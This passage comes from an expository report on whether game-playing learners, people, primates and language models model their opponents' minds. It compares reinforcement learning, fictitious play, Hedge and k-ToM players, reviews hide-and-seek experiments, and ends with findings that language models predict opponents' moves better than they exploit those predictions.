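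None of the parameters represents a prediction about the opponent. Economists call the case with $\delta = 1$ and $\rho = \varphi$ belief learning because its attractions equal the payoffs that a player with particular beliefs would expect. But the main difference in the formula between belief learning and reinforcement learning is $\delta$, the weight the player gives to payoffs from actions it didn't choose.

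Camerer and Ho fitted the parameters to part of the data from three sets of human experiments, then used them to predict the rest. The estimates of $\delta$ were generally around 0.5, so people reacted to a missed payoff about half as strongly as to one they had earned. They generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games, the class that includes rock-paper-scissors. So human learning in these experiments doesn't fit neatly into either learning with beliefs about the opponent or learning without them.

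Even a learner with $\delta = 0$ can end up playing the same way as a belief learner. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) compares reinforcement learning with a randomised form of fictitious play and shows that the average movement of both follows a perturbed version of the replicator dynamics. This is a standard equation in evolutionary theory, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

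Simplified versions of the two learners show why. Let $p_i$ be the probability of move $i$, $u_i$ its expected payoff against the opponent and $\bar u$ the player's average payoff. When the rate is small, Hedge's expected change in $p_i$ over one round is roughly

$$\eta\,p_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

Now take a reinforcement learner who chooses moves in proportion to their scores, with all payoffs positive. It plays move $i$ with probability $p_i$, so it credits that move with $p_i u_i$ on average. If its scores add up to $S$, the expected change in $p_i$ is roughly

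$$\frac{1}{S}\,p_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

The two expressions differ only in the factor in front, so both players drift in the same direction at different speeds, even though the second ignores the opponent's moves. Hopkins concludes that the two kinds of learning will in many cases have the same long-run behaviour. His result is about average movement, however, and in a single short match, a player that learns only from the moves it makes will be slower and more erratic.

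### What an explicit model adds

That difference in speed becomes large in poker. *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) compared learners with and without an explicit opponent model in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards: a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player holds one card and wins or loses one or two dollars per hand. A hand can end without either player showing a card.

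In Hoehn's main comparison, the scripted opponent acted second, and its two settings were how often it called a bet with the Queen and how often it bluffed with the Jack after the learner passed. The explicit modeller estimated these two probabilities and computed the best reply to its estimates. The implicit modeller used Exp3, Auer and colleagues' slot-machine version of Hedge, to choose among seven complete strategies. Six of these between them included a best reply to every possible setting, and the seventh was an equilibrium strategy. The implicit modeller scored each strategy by its winnings, without estimating anything about the opponent.

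Hoehn averaged the results over 30,000 matches of 900 hands. Against one opponent, the best reply earned 10 cents per hand. The strategy that Exp3 rated highest after 900 hands earned only about 4 cents, even with the best of the exploration settings Hoehn tried. The explicit modeller did far better. In a match of 200 hands it sometimes missed the best reply, but it usually found one that did better than equilibrium play.

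The equivalence between scores and beliefs fails here because the implicit modeller, Exp3, doesn't learn what its other strategies would have earned. It updates only the score of the strategy it was using. When the opponent calls a bet with the Queen, the explicit modeller revises one probability, and that changes the expected payoff of every strategy that sometimes opens with a bet, including those it wasn't using.

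At one point Hoehn attributes the explicit modeller's success to its attempt to understand the opponent's strategy, but his follow-up experiment suggests that much of its lead arose because the implicit modeller did not use all the information each hand provided. On any hand, several of the seven strategies would have made the same decisions as the one in use. When Hoehn credited all of them with the result, the implicit modeller came close to 10 cents per hand against the same opponent after 900 hands. It still learned more slowly than the explicit modeller against most opponents, and Hoehn suggests that more sharing of information is probably the only way for implicit modelling to catch up.

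An explicit model therefore has measurable practical value, because it lets a learner apply one observation to many decisions, including decisions it has not yet faced. But Hoehn's model was a very small policy model, consisting of two probabilities, so its advantage over Exp3 is not evidence about mentalizing.

### Where researchers draw the line

Game programmers use the word "model" broadly. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, sort opponent models into six kinds. They class fictitious play as "adaptive", the kind that learns from the opponent's moves during play. Their "environmental" kind covers learners that treat the opponent's behaviour as part of their surroundings. Goodman and Lucas don't consider this quite the same as having no model, because the opponent's behaviour still affects what the program learns. Win-stay lose-shift and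 Hedge would fit the environmental kind.

This puts Hedge and smoothed fictitious play in different categories even when they choose every move with the same probabilities. That is fine for sorting programs by how they were written, but it doesn't help classify a player whose inner workings are unknown, such as a large language model.

Goodman and Lucas use the term "theory of mind" only for programs that assume the other player is modelling them in return. None of our three learners does this. This requirement is stricter than having an agent model. For example, a card player who thinks "he has seen the ace, so he'll fold" attributes knowledge and a goal to her opponent without assuming that he has a model of her.

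*Playing is believing* (Chang and Kaelbling, 2001) instead classifies learners by how much history they can use and how much history they believe the opponent uses. Fictitious play uses the full history but assumes an opponent with no memory. Chang and Kaelbling point out that the best such a learner can do with its long record is to estimate a fixed mixture of moves and play the best reply to it. This fits fictitious play's failure against the two cycles, where the record contained the pattern but the learner could use it only to estimate frequencies.

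In the same scheme, Chang and Kaelbling list Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, with the learners that allow for an opponent with unlimited memory, assuming that the learner can see the opponent's probabilities after each round. Hedge's guarantee holds against such opponents, but the classification is odd because Hedge chooses as a smoothed player would if it expected the opponent to keep mixing moves in the same proportions. So a learner's "belief" in this scheme can't be inferred from its choices. For Hedge, it reflects the range of opponents that the guarantee covers.

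Chang and Kaelbling also built a learner that models how its opponent learns. Their PHC-Exploiter plays against policy hill climbers, which score each of their moves and shift their probabilities in small steps towards the highest-scoring one. It estimates the opponent's current mixture from recent moves, and its learning rate from how far that mixture has shifted. It then plays a decoy strategy, waits for the opponent to adjust, and switches. In matching pennies it gained an average of 0.08 points per round, while equilibrium play averages zero.

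The hill climber keeps only scores and probabilities for its own moves, and to exploit it, the Exploiter needs only estimates of its mixture and how fast that mixture changes. Chang and Kaelbling describe this as fooling an opponent that believes it faces a fixed strategy, but one could use the same two estimates to predict a thermostat's response to an open window.

### Judging by results

Riemer and colleagues avoid these disputes by asking only how well a player adapts. They argue that an explicit model belongs in the definition only if it allows behaviour that would be impossible without one. In reinforcement learning, methods with and without a model can express the same behaviours, so Riemer and colleagues leave the model out of their definition. They add that a player could predict another perfectly without describing its mental state, by relying on something that always varies with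 what the other player is considering.

Their measure is regret per round against the best possible play. For our three learners, using the earlier results, it comes out as follows:

| Opponent | Win-stay lose-shift | Fictitious play | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock, 100 rounds | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, repeated | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| Rock, scissors, paper, repeated | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.05 |

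A player choosing at random has a regret of 1.0 against each of these opponents. All three learners look excellent against the first opponent, but only one of their six results against the cycles is better than random play. Regret measures how well a learner copes with a particular opponent, so any general judgment of the learner depends on which opponents the experimenter chose.

It also gives high scores to learners that few people would credit with a theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues compared language models with a simple program, each playing against an opponent that never changed its move. The program kept scores for its own moves, with a separate set for each combination of the two players' last moves. Its regret was 0.083 per round, about the same as Hedge's. The best language model in that first experiment, Mixtral 8x7B, had a regret of 0.542. Riemer and colleagues can accept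 this ranking because they claim only to measure adaptation.

A weakness of their argument about expressiveness, however, is that two methods may be able to express the same behaviour and still need very different amounts of experience to learn it. Both of Hoehn's modellers could in principle arrive at the best reply, but only one got near it within 900 hands until he changed how the other shared credit. How a player represents its opponent matters for predicting what it will do in a new situation, even when its current scores don't reveal that representation.

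### The opponent's payoffs

Game theory offers a more formal criterion, based on the information a learner uses. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if no player's behaviour depends on the other players' payoffs. An uncoupled learner may still use its own payoffs and the full history of the game.

Our three learners and the transition table are all uncoupled, meaning that they don't use the opponent's payoffs. Suppose an experimenter announced that the opponent would now earn triple for winning with scissors, and left the learner's own payoffs unchanged. The announcement would not affect any of these learners, whereas a player who attributes a goal to the opponent should start to expect more scissors.

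This criterion matches the distinction between a policy model and an agent model better than the others. It also classifies Hedge and smoothed fictitious play the same way, as any test based on behaviour must.

Hart and Mas-Colell's paper proves that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Zero-sum games are easier. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* shows that two players using smoothed fictitious play in such a game quickly bring their average play close to equilibrium, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. So near-equilibrium frequencies in rock-paper-scissors are not evidence that either player has thought about what the other wants. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never settles. Even in games that aren't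 zero-sum, though, reaching equilibrium doesn't show that players know each other's goals. The theorem only rules out a guarantee across all games, and an uncoupled learner can still succeed in many of them.

Using the opponent's payoffs isn't enough for mentalizing either. A program can take both players' payoffs, calculate the equilibrium and play it without representing what this particular opponent knows or expects. A chess program chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will play strong ones. This attributes a goal of sorts to the opponent, but the programmer built in the assumption and the program applies it to every opponent.

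A player that infers goals from its opponent's moves is harder to classify. Suppose an opponent keeps playing paper even though it keeps losing, and the player concludes that something must be rewarding it for playing paper. The player is formally uncoupled, because it has used only its own payoffs and the history of the game, but it has a full agent model, because it has attributed a goal to its opponent. Checking whether a player is uncoupled is therefore informative only when the player has been told the opponent's payoffs and could have used them. If it ignores them, it isn't deriving its predictions from the goals those payoffs describe.

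Ordinary rock-paper-scissors can't show whether a player reasons about what its opponent wants. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent's payoffs are the player's own with the signs reversed, and a player who knows this and knows its own payoffs knows both sets. A player who reasons about what the opponent wants therefore works from the same numbers as one who has never considered it. To tell them apart on this point, an experimenter has to change the opponent's payoffs.

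## Do opponents that learn separate mentalizing from generic learning?

An experimenter can also keep the payoffs the same and use an opponent that learns. Such an adaptive opponent follows a rule that responds to the tested player's past moves. Simple examples are scripts that copy or beat the player's last move. An opponent that learns is harder to play against because it gets better at beating any habit the player has.

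In hide-and-seek with two hiding places, a wall and a tree, a hider that uses fictitious play hides in whichever place the seeker has searched less often. Repeating one move can beat an opponent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, but a seeker who always searches the wall loses to this hider in every round after the first.

A seeker can win most rounds without understanding the hider. Suppose it alternates between looking behind the wall and behind the tree, whatever happens. After each look behind the wall, the hider has counted one more look there than behind the tree, so it hides behind the tree, where the seeker looks next. The counts are then equal, and the hider chooses at random. The seeker therefore wins every second round for certain and half of the others on average, or 75% overall.

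The table gives long-run average scores per round, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. The second hider only avoids the place where the seeker looked last.

| Seeker | Hider that counts all past looks | Hider that avoids the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Always the wall | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fictitious play | 0 | −0.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | +0.33 | 0 |
| Alternating | +0.50 | +1.00 |

The best of these seekers ignores the hider. Swapping roles doesn't reveal this, because an alternating hider escapes a seeker who uses fictitious play just as reliably. Against a balanced mix of constant opponents, the same player would average zero. Beating a simple learner is therefore weaker evidence of mentalizing than passing the test with constant opponents, even though that test looks easier. The experimenter needs opponents that learn in more sophisticated ways.

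### From 0-ToM to 2-ToM

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) used a graded family of such opponents called k-ToM players, where ToM stands for theory of mind and k is the number of steps of belief about belief. Researchers have since also played them against language models.

A 0-ToM player tracks how often its opponent chooses each option. It allows for the possibility that the opponent's habits drift, so recent moves count for more. It stores its estimate as log-odds $\mu$, where 0 means 50%, and a function $s$ converts this back to a probability. Let $a$ be 1 if the seeker looked behind the wall and 0 if behind the tree. Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, give the update as

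$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu+\Sigma_{\text{new}}\,(a-s(\mu)),\qquad \frac{1}{\Sigma_{\text{new}}}=\frac{1}{\Sigma+\sigma}+s(\mu)(1-s(\mu))$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the player's uncertainty and $\sigma$ is the volatility, meaning how much drift the player expects. Suppose the estimate starts at 50%, with $\Sigma = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. Two looks behind the wall raise the estimate for the wall to 60% and then 67%. One look behind the tree then lowers it to 54%, whereas a simple count of two looks out of three would give 67%. With no volatility, 0-ToM essentially becomes fictitious play.

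Every k-ToM player then makes a noisy best reply to its prediction, and a parameter called the temperature controls the noise. In this report's terms 0-ToM has only a policy model. A 1-ToM player has more, because it assumes that it faces a 0-ToM player. Each round, it goes through these steps:

1. Work out from its own past moves what a 0-ToM opponent would now expect it to do.
2. Assume that the opponent wants to win, and predict its move from that expectation.
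3. Choose the best reply to the predicted move.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual move, and adjust its estimates of the opponent's volatility and temperature.

This is an agent model because 1-ToM bases its prediction on a belief and a goal that it attributes to its opponent. But the programmers built in the assumption that every opponent is a 0-ToM player, so 1-ToM can't detect any other kind of opponent.

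A 2-ToM player can infer its opponent's level to a limited extent. It considers two possibilities, 0-ToM and 1-ToM, and keeps a probability for each. Suppose both start at 50%, and the opponent makes a move that was 80% likely for a 0-ToM player and 30% likely for a 1-ToM player. The probability of 0-ToM rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 73%. Higher-level players do the same with more candidate levels.

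Devaine and colleagues simulated these players in hide-and-seek against a random opponent. 0-ToM tended to copy its opponent's recent moves, while 1-ToM tended to alternate its own. So 1-ToM's moves can look rather like those of the alternating seeker, even though 1-ToM reasons recursively.

### The influence rule

A simpler learning rule can do much of what 1-ToM does. In *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008) proposed a rule in which a player accounts for how its own moves influence the opponent.

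Let $p$ be the seeker's estimate of the chance that the hider picks the wall, and let $q$ be the hider's estimate of the chance that the seeker looks there. The hider wants to avoid the seeker, so with temperature $\beta$ a noisy best reply gives

$$p=s\!\left(\frac{1-2q}{\beta}\right)$$

After each look, the hider moves $q$ a fraction $k$ of the way towards what the seeker just did. A small rise in $q$ lowers $p$ by $2p(1-p)/\beta$ times as much. The seeker can't see $q$, but the equation above lets her recover it from $p$, since $1-2q=\beta s^{-1}(p)$. Substituting this and writing $\lambda$ for $k/\beta$ gives the last term of the rule, in the form that Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues use:

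$$p_{\text{new}}=p+\eta\,(a_{\text{hider}}-p)+\lambda\,p(1-p)\left(1-2a_{\text{seeker}}-\beta s^{-1}(p)\right)$$

The term with $\eta$ is ordinary learning from the hider's last move. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the seeker has just found the hider behind the wall. Ordinary learning raises $p$ to 0.65. The influence term then subtracts 0.20, because the hider has just seen her look behind the wall and will probably avoid it. This leaves $p$ at 0.45, so the seeker thinks the tree is slightly more likely next.

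The derivation refers to the hider's beliefs and goal, but a player using the rule needs only three constants, a running estimate and each side's last move. When $p$ is close to 0.5, the influence term amounts to expecting the opponent to move away from wherever the player just looked. A player could learn to expect that of a machine. Devaine and colleagues class the influence rule as a mentalizing model, whereas Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues call it "a generic way of dealing with environments that react to one's actions". The same formula can be described either way, as with Hedge and smoothed fictitious play.

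In simulations by Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, the influence rule beats 0-ToM but loses to 1-ToM and higher levels. Opponents at 1-ToM or above can therefore be used to distinguish the influence rule from deeper recursion.

Neuroscientists often use the influence rule as a measure of mentalizing. Hampton and colleagues scanned people's brains during a two-player game and found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked expectations that accounted for the player's influence on the opponent. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (2026), Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues had 33 people with damage to that region play against an algorithm that combined fictitious play with the influence rule. These participants earned as much as two comparison groups, and their fitted influence weights were no lower.

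Hsieh and colleagues conclude that higher-order mentalizing survived the damage. The influence model fitted best overall, but its average fit score per person was only about one point better than reinforcement learning's (306.28 against 307.42, where lower is better), so the data barely distinguish the two models for a typical individual. Hsieh and colleagues also treat alternation as a marker of theory of mind, although a player who alternates out of habit would produce the same pattern.

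### Hide-and-seek or slot machines

To avoid relying on scores alone, Devaine and colleagues gave people the same task with two descriptions. They recruited 29 people in Paris and excluded three who did very badly on a memory task, leaving 26. Each person played 60 rounds against each of four opponents under each description. One opponent chose at random with a 65% bias towards one option, and the others were 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM.

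In the social version, participants sat in a room together, and the experimenters told them they would play hide-and-seek against four different players. Each person then learned privately that they were a seeker. The laboratory forbids false instructions, so the experimenters never said that the opponents were the other people in the room. In the non-social version, participants chose between two slot machines, knowing that exactly one would pay out in each round. In both versions, participants had 1.3 seconds to choose and then saw which option had won.

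Devaine and colleagues measured earnings as correct choices minus incorrect ones. Averaged over the four opponents, people finished a 60-round game 1.79 points ahead in hide-and-seek and 1.28 points behind on the slot machines. How the game was described made no detectable difference against the biased random opponent and the most difference against 1-ToM. In hide-and-seek, people seemed to beat every opponent except 2-ToM, with which they broke even. On the slot machines, they beat the biased opponent, broke even with 0-ToM and lost to 1-ToM and 2-ToM.

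These effects are small. A lead of 1.79 points means winning 51.5% of rounds, and a deficit of 1.28 means winning 48.9%. The reported p-values, 0.008 for the gain and 0.047 for the loss, match a one-sided test against chance. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09 for the loss, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is stronger for the 3.07-point difference between the two versions, which has a reported p-value of 0.002.

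The description also changed how people played. On the slot machines, they tended to repeat their own last choice and to pick whichever option had just won. In hide-and-seek, they did less of both and tended to alternate. Devaine and colleagues fitted 13 learning models to the choices, plus a general statistical model based on both players' past moves. They estimated a nearly 100% probability that mentalizing models were the most common type among hide-and-seek players, and a 96% probability that non-mentalizing models were the most common type among slot-machine players. 2-ToM was the model that fitted hide-and-seek players most often.

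Among the non-mentalizing models, win-stay lose-shift seemed to fit the slot-machine choices best. But Devaine and colleagues found that their method could not always distinguish it from models that learn which move follows each short sequence of the opponent's moves, so they treat the estimates for individual models in that condition as only indicative. It is therefore unclear how sophisticated people's learning was when they thought they were gambling.

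### What the description changed

Everyone played hide-and-seek before the slot machines, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. Devaine and colleagues reply that practice should have raised those scores. They also argue that motivation hadn't dropped, because people did equally well against the biased opponent in both versions.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a clear effect against 1-ToM and none against the biased opponent doesn't show that the two effects differ. The direct test found no significant difference (p = 0.35), but it checked only for a steady change with the opponent's sophistication, so it could have missed an effect that peaked at 1-ToM.

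A more basic problem is that people expect a human opponent to react to them but don't expect this of a slot machine. The two descriptions may therefore have changed what people believed about cause and effect, as well as whether they thought about a mind. After the experiment, some participants said that the hiders were responding to their choices and that the slot machines followed complex sequences fixed in advance. A player who expects the payoffs to depend on her own past moves has a reason to look for the right kind of pattern, even if she doesn't think about a mind.

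Devaine and colleagues acknowledge that a warning about a hidden rule might have improved play on the slot machines. A third version could test this by telling people that the machine adjusts to their choices. If they then did as well as in hide-and-seek, the social description would have helped only by leading them to expect a reaction.

The model comparison has a related gap, because none of the simple rivals to mentalizing was a plain habit of alternating. Some of the evidence for mentalizing could therefore come from people who alternated more because they wanted to be unpredictable. The sequence-learning models track only the opponent's moves, and the simple models that directly account for the opponent's response to the player's own moves, including the influence rule, all belong to the mentalizing family. The general statistical description also included the player's own moves, but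 it needed up to 17 adjustable numbers, and the comparison method penalises complexity.

Participants completed seven other tests, including three standard theory-of-mind tasks and a questionnaire on empathy. None of these predicted scores in the games. Devaine and colleagues take this as evidence that general mental abilities don't explain the results. But if the games measure mentalizing, we would expect game scores to have some relation to scores on the standard theory-of-mind tasks. With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

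### Autistic and non-autistic players

Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues gave the same games to 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults in Quebec. Each person played 16 games of 60 rounds, facing each of the four opponents twice under each description. The games came in a pseudo-random order, which avoids the main flaw in the game order of the Paris experiment. Games paid up to $10 each in one repetition and up to one cent each in the other, but the stakes made no difference to performance.

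The non-autistic group did better in hide-and-seek than on the slot machines, but only against 1-ToM and 2-ToM. This time the effect of the description differed between opponents (p = 0.011). So the original pattern doesn't seem to depend on the order of the games. But the new experiment used the same descriptions, so it can't separate thinking about a mind from expecting a reaction.

The autistic group played the same way under both descriptions. They lost to 1-ToM and 2-ToM but beat 0-ToM, while the non-autistic group only broke even against 0-ToM. The influence rule fit most autistic players under both descriptions. This agrees with their scores, because the rule beats 0-ToM and loses to the higher levels. A researcher who had used 0-ToM as the only learning opponent would have ranked the autistic players as better at modelling opponents.

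Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues also estimated each player's depth of recursion. The non-autistic group had a higher estimated depth in hide-and-seek (one-sided p = 0.03), but the data didn't show that the group difference depended on how the game was described. Game scores correctly classified 73% of people as autistic or non-autistic, and adding the model estimates raised this to 79%. The estimates accounted for 62% of the variation in the severity of autistic participants' social symptoms.

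These figures suggest that the games measure something relevant to social life, but don't show that it is mentalizing. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues caution that a player who uses the influence rule is not "mind blind", and that the results don't mean autistic people can learn only in this way.

### Seven primate species

Because the task needs no language, researchers can also give it to other animals. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, tested 39 animals from seven species: chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans, two kinds of macaque, mangabeys and lemurs. A familiar caregiver hid food in one hand, and the animal got the food if it chose that hand. A program chose which hand the caregiver used. The program was a random sequence with a 65% bias, 0-ToM or 1-ToM. Each animal was meant to play four daily sessions of 60 rounds against each opponent.

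Before the test, the animals had to learn that only one hand held food and that they would get whatever was in the hand they chose. On average, they beat the biased sequence, so they understood the basic task. But they lost to both 0-ToM and 1-ToM.

Devaine and colleagues next calculated the probability that a mentalizing model described each animal's choices. The species averages ranged from 0.25 for mangabeys to 0.81 for chimpanzees, and they rose with brain volume but not with social group size. A cooperative version of the influence rule best described the great apes' choices, with an estimated share of 50%. Reinforcement learning and win-stay lose-shift best described the choices of the smaller-brained species, with estimated shares of 33% and 28%.

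In the cooperative version, the influence term changes sign. The animal expects the caregiver to learn which hand it prefers and to put the food there, so it tends to repeat its choice. This makes sense for an animal whose caregiver feeds it every day, but it loses against a program that hides the food in the other hand. The species that scored higher for theory of mind therefore tended to earn less.

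Apes that repeated their choices out of habit would look much the same and would lose to 0-ToM for the same reason. The non-mentalizing models in this comparison allowed for a fixed preference for one hand, but not for a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its result. A repetitive animal could therefore have received a high score for theory of mind because the cooperative models were the closest match available.

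Devaine and colleagues consider the objection that some species are just better at learning. They answer that all the species met the same training standard, that past rounds affected every species' choices over a similar span, and that higher mentalizing scores were associated with lower earnings. These are reasonable answers to the claim that general intelligence explains the differences, but they don't rule out a habit of repetition.

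They describe the influence rule as a precursor of theory of mind, or "proto-ToM", and found no strong evidence that the animals used the deeper recursion of k-ToM players. Their mentalizing scores count the influence rule as a form of theory of mind. If we instead treat it as a generic way of learning about things that react, much of the evidence for theory of mind in the apes disappears.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

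Opponents that learn also make regret harder to interpret. Ordinary regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, but an adaptive opponent would have moved differently if the player had made different moves.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this can matter. In one version, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the next 99, for a total of 104. Cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3 points, because tit-for-tat defected in every round after the first, so the player has no regret by the ordinary measure. But a player who cooperated from the start would have earned 300, because tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating too.

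In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which uses this second comparison. It measures how many more points the player would have scored with the alternative strategy if the opponent had reacted to it. Compared with constant cooperation, the defector's policy regret is 196 points. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, because an opponent might punish a bad first move for the rest of the match.

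A learner such as Hedge can therefore meet its guarantee and miss a much better outcome, but the guarantee does limit its losses in hide-and-seek. The totals for always looking behind the wall and always looking behind the tree sum to zero, so the better of the two is never negative. By the bound given earlier, a suitably tuned Hedge player loses at most about 9 points on average over 60 rounds, even to 2-ToM. Fictitious play has no such protection and loses about 30 points over the same number of rounds to a player who alternates.

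*Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games* (Munoz de Cote and Jennings, 2010) shows how to find such exploits systematically in two-action games. In its example, a zero-sum game, the planner earns 2 when the players choose different actions, loses 1 when both choose action 1, and loses 2 when both choose action 2. At equilibrium, the planner earns about 0.29 per round.

Now suppose the opponent makes its best reply to the planner's last two moves. If both were action 1, it chooses action 1, so the planner chooses action 2. If they differed, it chooses action 2, so the planner chooses action 1. The planner can therefore repeat the cycle 1, 1, 2 and earn the maximum of 2 every round.

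Against a fictitious player that remembers every move, the best plan is a seven-round cycle that uses action 1 four times. In the right order, this cycle earns about 1.8 per round. The opponent's overall counts are accurate, but it does not detect that the planner times each move to exploit them.

Even learners with a no-regret guarantee are exploitable in some games that aren't zero-sum. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in 2019 that a planner playing against a learner such as Hedge can sometimes earn more than it would by committing to any fixed mixture of moves.

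### Could a longer memory be enough?

The planner in these examples has an agent model. It uses the opponent's payoffs and the beliefs the opponent will form from past moves. However, Munoz de Cote and Jennings point out that Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, could learn to play against the short-memory opponent without this information. Q-learning keeps a score for each action in each situation. If the situation is the player's own last two moves, there are four situations and two actions, so the learner can learn the cycle with just eight scores, without representing the opponent.

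The k-ToM opponents are harder because their responses change as they learn, but they are still programs whose moves depend on the history of the game. In simulations against a random opponent, a weighted sum of both players' past moves predicted 86% of 0-ToM's choices and 72% of choices at the most sophisticated level. A seeker who predicted even 60% of an opponent's moves would finish a 60-round game 12 points ahead, far more than people managed. However, the simulated opponents would probably have become less predictable against a player who was trying to exploit them.

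Devaine and colleagues accept that enough training could in principle replace mentalizing, but reply that people's performance hardly improved within a session. This is evidence against slow pattern learning in those people, though we can infer little from it about a generic learner that has more rounds to practise or has met similar opponents before.

An agent model should help most early in the match. A 1-ToM player starts with a theory of how its opponent learns and has to estimate only a volatility and a temperature, whereas a learner without that theory has to discover the whole pattern. In the Paris experiment, the gap between hide-and-seek and the slot machines became significant after about 15 rounds, which is too soon for people to have filled in a large table. They must have started with useful expectations, although expecting the opponent to react may have been enough.

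Changing the opponent during the match makes the test harder for a generic learner. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most people can adjust their strategy when their opponent's sophistication changes, though individuals differ considerably. A 2-ToM player can make some of these adjustments by shifting probability from one opponent level to another, while a learner with a single table has to overwrite it with new experience. But a learner that keeps several tables and uses whichever has predicted best lately could also recover quickly, if it has already met each type of opponent.

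## Do a language model's predictions about its opponent guide its play?

Researchers can ask a language model what its opponent will do next, which they can't do with an ape or a copy of Hedge. If the model keeps answering correctly, that shows it can predict its opponent's moves when asked, but not that it uses those predictions to choose its own.

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that tests designed for people need only measure the first, because we assume that a person who can predict someone will use the prediction. Whether a language model will do so is an open question. A graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), has since given the "literal–functional gap" its own section.

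Literal theory of mind can include predicting beliefs, intentions or emotions, but the experiments measure only predictions of the opponent's next move, so a policy model is enough to do well. Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the percentage of moves the language model predicts correctly, and functional theory of mind, as before, by the regret per round against the best possible play. They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the language model's predictions. If the language model's own regret is much higher than this player's, it isn't making good use of its predictions.

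Against a constant opponent in rock-paper-scissors, we can work out this imaginary player's regret from the model's prediction accuracy. Suppose the opponent plays rock. If the model predicts scissors, the best reply to that prediction is rock, which ties and scores one point less than a win. If it predicts paper, the best reply is scissors, which loses and scores two points less than a win. When both errors are equally common, each wrong prediction adds an average of 1.5 points of regret.

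### Accurate predictions and poor play

Riemer and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta released in 2023, against an opponent that never changed its move. The model predicted 92.1% of the moves correctly over 100 rounds. A player who followed those predictions would have had a regret of about 0.12, but the model's regret was 0.857. It averaged about 0.14 points per round in a game where it could have won nearly every time.

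The table shows this result with some of the others from the same game.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 91.1% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step | 39.3% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
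| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Training can improve one ability while weakening the other. At all three sizes of Llama 2, the version tuned to follow instructions predicted its opponent less accurately than the original but played slightly better.

Riemer and colleagues read the Llama 2 result as knowledge that the model doesn't use. The way they obtained the predictions may overstate what the model knows. The prompt described every earlier round in the same words, including the opponent's move, and stopped just before the opponent's next move. The experimenters then checked which move the model rated most likely to come next in the text. After 30 nearly identical sentences in which the opponent plays rock, a language model will predict another one because the text is repetitive. When the experimenters instead asked Mixtral a question about the opponent's next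 move, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. Its regret in that format was 0.88, compared with 0.61 for a player who followed its predictions, so the gap between its play and its predictions was much smaller.

Mixtral also correctly predicted about 97% of moves by constant partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, but it played both games badly. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two options and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. If they match, one option pays the first player 10 and the second 7, and the other reverses these payoffs. Mixtral's regret was 2.06 points per round in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.95 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma result is weak evidence of whether predictions guide play, because defecting is the best reply to a constant partner whatever that partner does. A model that cooperates there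 may simply be inclined to cooperate.

### Good play and poor predictions

The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, played as well as the table-based learner, although it got more than a third of its predictions wrong. If it had followed them, its regret would have been about seven times as high.

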